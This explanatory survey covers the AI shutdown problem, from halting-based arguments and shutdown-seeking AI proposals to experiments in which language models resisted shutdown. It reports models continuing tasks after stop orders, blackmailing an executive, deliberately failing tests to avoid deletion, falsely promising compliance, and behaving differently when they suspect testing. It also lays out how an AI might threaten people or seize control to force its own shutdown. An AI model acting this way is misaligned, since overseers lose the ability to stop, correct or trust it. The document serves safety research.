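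Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function with a growing penalty for time, U = R − C(t), where R is the reward for the result and C(t) eventually exceeds any possible reward. If R is never more than 100 and the penalty after t minutes is e^(0.1t), the penalty exceeds the largest reward after about 46 minutes. This gives the AI a reason to halt, as negative rewards do for the ideal agent AIXI. It does not guarantee halting, as they say it does, because the AI may fail to act on that reason or may not be pursuing that function at all. A counter that cuts the power works regardless of the AI's goals.

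A guarantee that a machine will stop does not limit what it does first. A program that turns both lights green and then halts meets the requirement. Its effects can also continue after it halts, for example if it copies itself to another computer in its last second. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make an AI aligned and only makes it possible in principle to check alignment.

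### Systems that never stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that halting machines do not solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a queue of people in which some stand ahead of others. Some statements are true in every finite structure of a given kind. For example, in every finite queue with anybody in it, somebody is last.

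Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, the standard language for such relations, that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of M, using a grid that records what is in each memory cell at each moment until M halts. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts, so the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list all such truths, one could run it alongside M until either M halted or the negation appeared on the list, which would solve the halting problem.

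Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check any single finite machine, though in the worst case the search is impossibly long. But an AI that rewrites itself might become any of infinitely many finite machines, and he argues that a guarantee for it would have to cover them all. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide every question of that kind.

The main reply also applies to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which does not rule out the one proof the designer needs about the machines that this AI could become. The proof about queues covers infinitely many cases in a few lines. Similarly, the rule that a light turns green only after the other is red prevents two greens on every correctly working computer that follows it, however much memory the computer has.

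Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem concerns a safety property and a fixed rule that turns every program into its successor. Its assumptions are that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never produces any output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule will leave its safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the rule does not change whether this program is safe".

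He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it, as a small example shows. In this example, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input. Under the rewriting rule, the new program first runs the old one on the input 0. If the output is 0, the new program runs forever. Otherwise, it runs the old program on its own input and returns the result plus 1.

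This rule satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. It makes a program that always answers 0 unsafe, for instance, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule will preserve its safety. But if the first program always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next version always answers 3, and so on. Each version does something new, yet one short proof covers them all. Adding 1 to a positive number never gives 0, so every version answers every input.

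The argument makes the common mistake of inferring "no certificate is possible for this program" from "no algorithm works for every program". Gumbau Mezquita nearly concedes this when he writes, in a discussion of practical safeguards, that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the AI would lose some capacity for self-improvement. He could reply that such an AI is not truly general. But then "general" means that nobody has limited what the AI may become, and it is unsurprising that nobody can certify a system that might become any program. The Löbian obstacle is a greater problem for Yudkowsky's original plan, because it affects even a carefully designed AI that requires a proof before each rewrite.

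Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to supervisors that rely on their own judgement, but it does not apply to one that only checks proofs, which can be a short, fixed program.

His strongest result is about testing. Suppose a checker approves any version of an AI that behaves well on a finite set of test inputs. Then there is a series of unsafe versions that the checker will always approve. If it tests one version on inputs 0 to 100 and the next on 0 to 101, the first can misbehave from 101 onwards and the second from 102. More tests only change where the misbehaviour can start. A proof that works from the program's text can avoid this weakness.

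## Whether an AI that wants to stop would stop harmlessly and be of use

Testers can miss a dangerous ability, especially one that an AI is hiding. Conitzer's safety valve does not rely on testers, because the AI's own goal is to use any such ability to reach its off button. Conitzer set out what would have to be true for this to work in an informal theorem. He describes each AI by a list of scores, one per ability, and concludes that people will never build an AI with dangerous scores if four assumptions hold:

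- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that already lets an AI out of the weak inner enclosure and gives it access to the button.
- People will build an AI between those two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will leave the enclosure and press the button immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger systems.

To prove the theorem, suppose people built a dangerous AI. They would already have built a weaker one that pressed its button, and they would have stopped there, so they could not have built the dangerous one.

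The proof is so short that its conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions. Conitzer considers them strong and wrote them down mainly to show how hard it is to make the method foolproof.

### An exit for every dangerous ability

The designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and give the AI a way to stop that is easier than using that ability to do harm. This is difficult even for an AI that only answers questions by text, since it might talk a scientist into running a program for it.

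Conitzer doubts that people could safely avoid the problem by sealing the AI off completely and reading its work only after switching it off, because the work could contain something written to trick them into restarting the AI outside the enclosure. The AI would have a reason to include such a trick if it suspected that people were looking at its work before switching it off.

An exit must also be hard enough that the AI does some work first. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* lists the possibility that no suitable puzzle exists, because any puzzle is either within reach of every useful AI or too hard for a dangerous one to solve in time. For example, an AI that handles customer complaints has to understand what people are thinking, so it might solve a puzzle about that and shut down before answering a single complaint. That would be safe, but the AI would be useless for the job.

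### No large jumps

Suppose an AI needs a hacking score of 40 to leave the inner enclosure and 70 to leave the outer one. If a company builds successive AIs with scores of 30, 50 and 75, the second can reach the button and shuts itself down, and the company gets its warning. If the company goes straight from 30 to 75, the first AI able to reach the button can also ignore it and escape. Goertzel expected gradual progress and Yudkowsky feared a sudden jump, so they would disagree about how likely the second case is.

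The assumption also has to hold for everyone who builds powerful AI. A company that evaluates every version carefully gets no warning from a rival that skips a step. A commenter on the Meeseeks post also suggested that training might produce a second decision-maker inside the AI, with its own goals, that becomes dangerous before the AI that wants to stop does. Zhang, who wrote the post, replied that this was mostly beyond the scope of the idea.

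### Teaching the AI to want shutdown

The assumption that the AI presses the button immediately can fail in more ways than the others. For one, the AI may never have learned the goal. Goldstein and Robinson suggested rewarding an AI during training for pressing a shutdown button. A commenter on their draft objected that a model trained on many different tasks would learn to press the button only in the one environment that rewarded it. In any other environment, it would recognise the difference and have no reason to look for a button.

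Writing the goal into a language model's instructions avoids that problem, but Conitzer points out that the model's earlier training also affects what it does. A model trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone shutdown until it had done its secondary task as well as possible, even if that meant making major changes to the world.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how an AI can come to value the steps towards a goal instead of the goal. Designers often reward useful steps because this speeds up learning. An AI that learns its rewards from people's choices can make the same mistake, since people choose some things only for what they lead to.

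Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0 points per step. Suppose it has a 1% chance per step of moving to an intermediate state, worth −1. From there it can go to the goal, worth 20, before returning to the ordinary state. An agent that keeps moving earns about 0.19 points per step on average. If the agent has instead learned to value the intermediate state at +1, it calculates that moving on earns about 0.21 points per step and staying in that state earns 1, so it stays. Its true score is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and his co-authors proved that even a slight confusion between means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

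Shutdown is an extreme case because an agent can do it only once. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points, but the agent has also learned to value opening the safe that holds the shutdown button at 1 point each time. If it values future points as much as immediate ones, it does better to open and close the safe forever than to press the button.

Something similar has happened in a video game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to get a key, and in the version that Marklund and colleagues describe, completing the level ends the game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using rewards learned from people. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, collecting the learned reward for being near the key. Designers could avoid this by rewarding only a completed shutdown, but the AI would then learn more slowly.

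An AI might also learn to shut down as many times as possible. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft imagined such an AI taking control of both the off switch and the on switch and alternating between them forever.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their method doesn't help with an AI that never acquired the goal of shutting down and pretends to be safe until its makers release it. Nor does it help if the AI's goals later change, as people's sometimes do.

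### What has to be off

An AI that wants to shut down may still leave copies and helpers running. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler imagines people telling a machine to turn itself off and then facing an army of its "minions and hired help", still keen to do its original job. He suggests that the machine count anything it builds as part of its own body and tell its subcontractors to stop. He also suggests an idle period before it switches off, during which its utility depends on taking none of its earlier actions. This would give it a reason to call off its helpers. But the rule would be hard to apply to a program that strangers have copied, or to an idea the machine has planted in somebody's mind.

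A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft asked what "off" would mean for a group of agents running on one language model. Each calculation of the next piece of text ends on its own almost immediately. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may be stored on many computers, and some copies may be compressed, retrained or merged with other models. Goldstein replied that an AI with human-level intelligence would probably have some idea of what counts as itself, and that designers could use that idea to define shutdown. The commenter doubted that there was any fact about which copies were the same AI.

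*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that a little training can change what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was a particular running process, and others that they were a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes about survival. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its weights and hand its work to an identical copy running elsewhere.

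| What the model learned that it was | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |

The models were choosing between written options, not facing a real shutdown, and nobody had trained them to want one. But the results suggest that "shut yourself down" could mean different things to different AIs. If an AI identified with its running process, its goal would be met once that process ended, even if other copies were still running. If it identified with its weights, it would have to delete every copy of them. Goldstein and Robinson consider it especially dangerous for an AI to regard all similar systems as itself, because it might try to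 destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the narrow case, in which an agent's goals refer only to that agent. Its copies are separate agents, so it need not care what happens to them, and each copy would want its own shutdown. That is probably safer than an AI with a reason to hunt down its copies, but people would have to give every copy a reliable shutdown button.

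### Successors and restarts

A shutdown-seeking AI might build other AIs to help it earn its shutdown. If people promise to switch it off once it has made enough paperclips, it could create specialist AIs for each part of the job, and these might not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would face the same problem as its makers, since a helper might learn the wrong goal or cause trouble. It would therefore want safe helpers, and giving them a shutdown goal is a general way to make them safe.

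A commenter objected that an AI that wants to shut down only needs a helper it builds to behave until that shutdown. The AI might build a research assistant and keep it under control until people had inspected the work and allowed the AI to shut down. The assistant could then start trying to escape. This objection is convincing. A rule that the AI must shut down its helpers first would answer it, but only if people could check that the AI had declared them all.

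Hao and Ho also asked models to choose how to train a more capable successor. Models without the extra training chose to make the successor follow the operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. This somewhat supports the idea that an AI would pass on what it identifies with. But these versions were also less likely to make the successor follow the operator, which shows little of the caution that Goldstein and Robinson expect.

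An AI that wants to stay off might also build a successor to guard it. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an AI that creates another agent to take over all the matter in the universe, so that nothing can ever switch the first AI back on. In a simpler version from a commenter on the Meeseeks post, the successor kills everyone who might restart the AI.

According to Arbital, a real solution would make a general AI switch itself off and do nothing else, even if it could bring about any outcome. A rock doesn't qualify, because the same system has to be able to make paperclips when that is its goal. Giving every outcome the same utility doesn't work either, because the AI would have no reason to prefer shutdown, and whatever its internal systems happened to do next might be coherent and harmful.

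Goldstein and Robinson preferred a goal of permanent shutdown, so that the AI would have no reason to protect itself for a later restart. But that goal also gives it a reason to prevent a restart. An AI whose goal is to shut down once doesn't have that reason, but if somebody restarts it, it will already have achieved its goal, and nobody knows what it will do next.

Zhang proposed making the AI so short-sighted that it would shut down as soon as it could, without considering what came later. Tyler illustrates the problem with short-sightedness by describing a machine that values nothing after the year 2100, so it doesn't care what its waste does afterward. An AI that doesn't care about the world after its shutdown likewise has no reason to avoid damaging it, but making the AI care would give it a reason to control that world.

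The shutdown itself could also do damage, for instance if the AI used a nuclear bomb to destroy itself. Conitzer's button should make any other method more trouble than it is worth, but the AI might help other AIs shut down before pressing the button. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will decide, so the AI's decision to help others would be evidence that they were helping it. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down without help from other AIs, and takes the example as a warning about how carefully people would have to word the goal.

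### Preparing first

The AI might also take control of the building before pressing the button, to make the button more reliable. Suppose it gets only one try, preparing raises its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99, and people who stop the preparations will keep it running forever. If there is a 10% chance that people stop the preparations, preparing gives a 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 chance of shutdown, which is below 0.95, so the AI presses the button now. If there is a 1% chance, preparing gives a 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 chance of shutdown, so the AI prepares.

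Goldstein and Robinson's argument that the AI should simply press the button is therefore weakest for a very capable AI, which people are least likely to catch. Their suggestion that people could respond to an attempted takeover by letting the AI shut down weakens the argument further. If people always did so, preparing would give the AI with a 10% chance of failure a 0.891 + 0.10 = 0.991 chance of shutdown.

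| Chance that people stop the preparations | What people do then | Chance of shutdown if it prepares | Chance if it presses now | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Keep it running | 0.891 | 0.95 | Press now |
| 1% | Keep it running | 0.980 | 0.95 | Prepare |
| 10% | Switch it off | 0.991 | 0.95 | Prepare |
| 100% | Switch it off | 1.000 | 0.95 | Prepare |

Switching the AI off may still be right once an attempt is under way, even though the AI then gains from an attempt that was certain to fail.

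Designers could make preparation less attractive by allowing more than one try. If two presses fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, which is better than anything in the table except certain shutdown. They could also make the AI value shutdown less the later it comes. If each step of delay reduces that value by 1% and preparing takes ten steps, the value of preparing falls from 0.980 to about 0.89, and pressing now is better again.

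### Provoking people into pressing the button

The last row of the table describes an AI that gets people to switch it off by alarming them. Several commenters on Goldstein and Robinson's draft thought this was the main problem with the idea. People would want a powerful AI to do difficult work, such as research on AI safety, and it is much easier to fail disastrously than to do such work well. One commenter wrote that an AI could ensure its shutdown by arranging to kill thousands of people. Another saw no compelling reason for the AI to stop at threats, as long as it could do still more harm if people left it running.

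One reply is that any AI whose success depends on people might threaten them, and that people should commit to switching off a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work but have a reason to build a better one.

The critic answered by comparing a shutdown-seeking AI with one that wants to make staples. If the staple-making AI threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a factory, it takes a risk, because people will try to switch it off and it could then make no staples. A shutdown-seeking AI wants to be switched off, so the usual defence against a threat would give it what it wants. The critic is right that this removes an important deterrent.

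In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that successful manipulation would do little harm, because it would only result in a shutdown. That may be true if the AI persuades somebody to press the button, but not if it hurts people to get their attention. In the published version, they propose punishing misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce the AI's computing power until it is nearly off and can no longer hurry them. Suppose the AI could get switched off in ten hours by doing its task, or in one hour by making a threat. If threats instead led to 100 hours of near-shutdown, doing the task would be the quicker way to get switched off.

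A slow shutdown works only if people still control the AI's computing power and the AI believes that they will keep to the policy. People would find it hard to keep to the policy if the AI had set up a bomb that would go off unless they switched the AI off completely. Goldstein and Robinson's reply therefore works much better for their own example, an AI that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute animals, than for an AI that can kill people.

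Thorstad does not assume that it is bad for an AI to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An AI that warned people it was about to cause harm would be helping them. But a shutdown-seeking AI may benefit from creating the danger.

These incentives are also a problem for Conitzer's hope that the shutdown goal could be added harmlessly to other safety measures. If an AI's other goals were safe, adding the shutdown goal would give it its first reason to threaten anybody.

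### What people do after a shutdown

Even if the AI shuts down as intended, the theorem still requires people to stop building stronger systems. Conitzer fears that they would instead make the exits harder to reach and try again. They might convince themselves that the ability the AI had used was harmless, or they might fix that one weakness and then meet a danger they hadn't foreseen. If each new barrier had a 10% chance of keeping a dangerous AI from shutting itself down in time, the chance of getting through ten rounds safely would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

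Goldstein and Robinson, however, see the chance to try again as a main attraction of their method. Each position makes sense in some cases. If the AI found a trivial way to reach the button, such as an unlocked safe, people can lock the safe and learn from the mistake. If it used an ability that the button was there to detect, making the button harder to reach removes the protection. But people have to tell these cases apart while the company is losing money on an AI that won't run. They may also find it hard to change the AI's goal, because an AI that wants to shut down has a reason to resist losing that goal.

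An AI that has shut itself down also does nothing to prevent harm from other AIs. A rival developer can build the same AI without the shutdown goal, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that even a few such developers could create serious risks. A similar problem can arise among copies of one AI. Suppose one of a hundred copies has lost the goal, through retraining or because a user disabled it. If all the copies gain a dangerous ability, the other 99 shut themselves down and only the faulty one keeps running.

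### How useful the AI would be

An AI that wants to shut down may spend its time looking for a way to do so instead of working. Conitzer thinks this could well happen if someone simply gave one of today's language models this goal. He expects more capable AIs to try only briefly, since companies anyway want AIs that make good decisions. Even so, a company might leave out the shutdown goal just to save that time.

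The AI might also refuse the bargain. A commenter on the Meeseeks post argued that withholding shutdown until the AI has done its work is a threat. An AI that wished nobody had created it might reason that people build such AIs only because they expect them to give in, and refuse to work so that building them would not be worthwhile. Zhang replied that an AI capable of this reasoning had already gone beyond what he wanted from it, and that he would then want it to shut down rather than finish the task. Shutting down would protect people, but the AI would do no work.

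Some commenters objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes it did not exist. Zhang agreed that such an AI might suffer if it had experiences. But he thought comparing it to a suicidal person might be misleading, because an unmet wish to shut down might be no worse for an AI than any other unmet goal.

If the method works well for years, people may come to depend on the AI. Conitzer describes a society that relies heavily on a powerful AI until one day it reaches the button. People could go back to an earlier version if the loss did no immediate damage. But if the AI had used a newly published discovery to get out, earlier versions might be able to use the same discovery. This is another reason he prefers exits that an AI either finds straight away or never finds. Tyler recommends regularly switching off and inspecting any very capable machine, which would also show people whether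 they could manage without it. He expects them to resist because the machine would be so useful.

Stopping is much more useful when an AI does it only in response to a particular risk. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. Some runs included an instruction to quit whenever the model could not rule out harm or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, this instruction raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by an average of only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score rose by 0.97, but its helpfulness fell by 0.31.

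Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because the tasks were chosen to go wrong. Without the instruction, the models averaged only about 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness, so quitting could not lower the score much. When Bonagiri and colleagues only told the models that they could quit, safety rose by 0.17. None of these models had the goal of stopping. They ended a single task and explained why, so they had no reason to provoke anyone or look for a way out. But because they lacked that goal, the instruction would do nothing to stop a model that had decided to ignore it.

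Goldstein and Robinson address the problem of usefulness with a two-stage plan. Developers would first test their methods on shutdown-seeking AIs and then build AIs with ordinary goals. The finished AIs would have no reason to manipulate their users into switching them off, but they would also lack the tripwire.

The first stage could still show roughly how capable an AI has to be to break out of a given enclosure, whatever its goals. Its results would be a poor guide to how AIs with other goals behave, because a shutdown-seeking AI reveals a new ability by using it to reach the button, while an AI with an ordinary goal may have a reason to hide the same ability until after its release.

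## What current models do when told to shut down

Companies now run language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, so researchers can tell a model to stop halfway through a task and count how often it does. If instrumental convergence applies to these models, they should sometimes keep going, because a model can't finish its task once it has stopped.

### The mathematics-problem experiment

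Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. As Thorstad describes the experiment, a model worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it was told that the next use of the command would shut it down. The team counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

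The earlier prompts did not include an instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

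The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers put standing orders in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports that models resisted more often when Schlatter's team moved the instruction there. Some resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

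Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why models resist shutdown. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to fetch the problem that would shut it down, so looking around first and then complying counted as a failure. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version of the experiment.

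| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The next problem will trigger a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the way to do it is to keep fetching problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

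With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let itself be stopped, and that it was unclear which took priority. The model's written reasoning supports this. When it had advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. One author compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume the announcement is part of the game.

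A thousand episodes without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even in their version of the experiment, Schlatter's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs. They saw a real risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but little evidence that the models valued survival for its own sake.

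### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested models in a simulated company, where each model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. Rules against such behaviour in the system prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero.

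Conflicting instructions do not fully explain this. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted Lynch's team as finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the model replacing them had the same goals. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the description of the replacement. Lynch's team suspected that the causes were a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the set-up.

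When Anthropic published the experiment, it knew of no such case in real use, according to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The prompts may also have mattered. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never stress it in their prompts. But Dawn Song's team in California left out that emphasis and still found models protecting other models from shutdown.

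### From a mathematics test to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He doubts that this is much evidence about whether an AI would resist when its actions were about to cause human extinction or something comparable. Schlatter's experiment was a single study of a single task, and resisting shutdown in it harmed nobody. Once the models were instructed to comply, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, so Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve might count against widespread resistance. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version, clearer instructions removed the behaviour. Thorstad adds that an AI may have several goals, and that a catastrophe would ruin many of them.

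His point about Grok 4 holds only with the added instruction. Without it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often. His point about harm is harder to dismiss, because models that kept doing easy sums were not asked to weigh that work against anyone's life. The blackmail experiment does involve harm, but far less than a catastrophe would.

The best answer to Thorstad comes from a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, who was not surprised that explicit instructions work on today's models. In the commenter's view, a model can infer that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and still give more weight to a direct order. The order blocks one action but leaves the model's reasoning in place. That reasoning also favours many other unwanted actions, which developers would have to forbid one by one, and training on longer tasks will probably strengthen it. The strength of the reasoning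 is therefore the central issue, rather than whether an instruction can override it.

One of the authors replied that a goal from a prompt is much less dangerous than a lasting goal of the model's own. If developers can set a model's goal in plain language, they can also instruct it to put obeying people first. The commenter thought the risk would be about the same, because a model given a new goal every day could work out each time that staying on would help it achieve that goal.

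The commenter is right that obedience to a clear order does not refute instrumental convergence. The coffee robot would also leave its switch alone if its utility function gave enough weight to orders. But the commenter explains how resistance might spread to more serious cases without showing that it will. A general order to obey people would be enough only if it worked in situations its writers had not foreseen. Schlatter's team needed three attempts to word an order that worked on Grok 4, even in a situation the team had designed.

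### Protecting the task or the model

Newer tests cover far more situations. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several from late 2026, in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, knowing the report will get it deactivated.

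The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad and includes an agent that protests and then complies, but only about 15% of the self-preservation cases were this mild. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the step the person needed never happened. Agents resisted most often, at 69%, when they had to give up access or computing power. Their rate of resistance to shutdown was near the middle of the situations tested.

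Zhang, Li and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time, which let them separate an agent's concern for its task from its concern for itself. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. It gave its own fate as the reason in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. In another comparison, agents deliberately did badly on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion and in 5% when the score had no consequences, a difference that conflicting instructions alone would not produce.

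In other comparisons, though, resistance looks more like misguided helpfulness than a wish to survive. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agents were still wrong to resist, because telling the person about the notes would have been enough. Agents were also at least as likely to protect an ordinary software tool from a cost cut as to protect themselves.

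In 35% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step and never did, so an operator who read only the conversation would miss much of this behavior.

### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

The simulated person in those scenarios leaves the decision to the agent, whereas an operator would normally just give an order. *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Elliott Thornley, introduces a way to test how models respond to such orders during everyday programming. The method can use the record of any agent's work session, real or simulated. It cuts the record off at some point, inserts a request to stop and has a model respond.

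An agent has good reason to doubt a sudden order to stop, because an attacker could have hidden it in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a separate program to check the request's digital signature. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks and a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. With six wordings of the request, ten positions for it and seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

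The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in SurvAIval but did not exceed 1.1% here, so a model's behaviour in one kind of test evidently does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

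Failures were much more common in a separate set of runs without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests to stop in files and other data that the agents read. The right response to these requests was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a false request, no check |
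|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and giving agents a way to confirm orders removes most, but not all, of the resistance. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Agents often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a warning that it was running out of its text allowance, which ended with an order to stop, and took it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

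These tests cover only part of the shutdown problem. They measure what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The agents' goals also came from their prompts, and Biyani and colleagues note that an agent with a harmful goal acquired in training might resist more. Finally, the agents only chose a response. The test program blocked any further work, and a decision to stop did not switch anything off.

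### Models that stop

The joke predicts the opposite behaviour, and the false requests come closest to producing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned its work in 26 of 32 cases because of a sentence in a data file. Stopping is safe in the way a halted program is safe, but it means that anyone who could edit a file could stop the agent. The model obeyed the wrong person, and there is no sign that it preferred to be off.

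Models can also end their own work when a developer lets them. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the option to end abusive chats. Using it ends one conversation but doesn't shut down the model, which continues in all its others. The models that quit risky tasks in the experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues were likewise following an instruction about when to stop.

The coding agents in SurvAIval that uninstalled themselves without resistance went further, since uninstalling would have removed them permanently, but someone had asked them to do it. In none of these cases did a model with good values consider the world and decide, unasked, that people would be better off without it. Tests that begin with a request to stop could not reveal such a model even if one existed.

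### When a model suspects a test

A model that behaves differently in tests than in real use can pass a shutdown test and still resist a real shutdown. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that in the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the threat was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of episodes, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended.

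To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs but never in real use, and resorts to blackmail at Claude Opus 4's two rates. Testers would measure

0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1% ≈ 8.4%,

although the rate in real use would be 55.1%. Now suppose that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Out of 1,000 test runs, only about 40 would reveal anything. If all 40 went well, the true rate in real use could still be about 7%, whereas 1,000 informative runs would have limited it to 0.3%.

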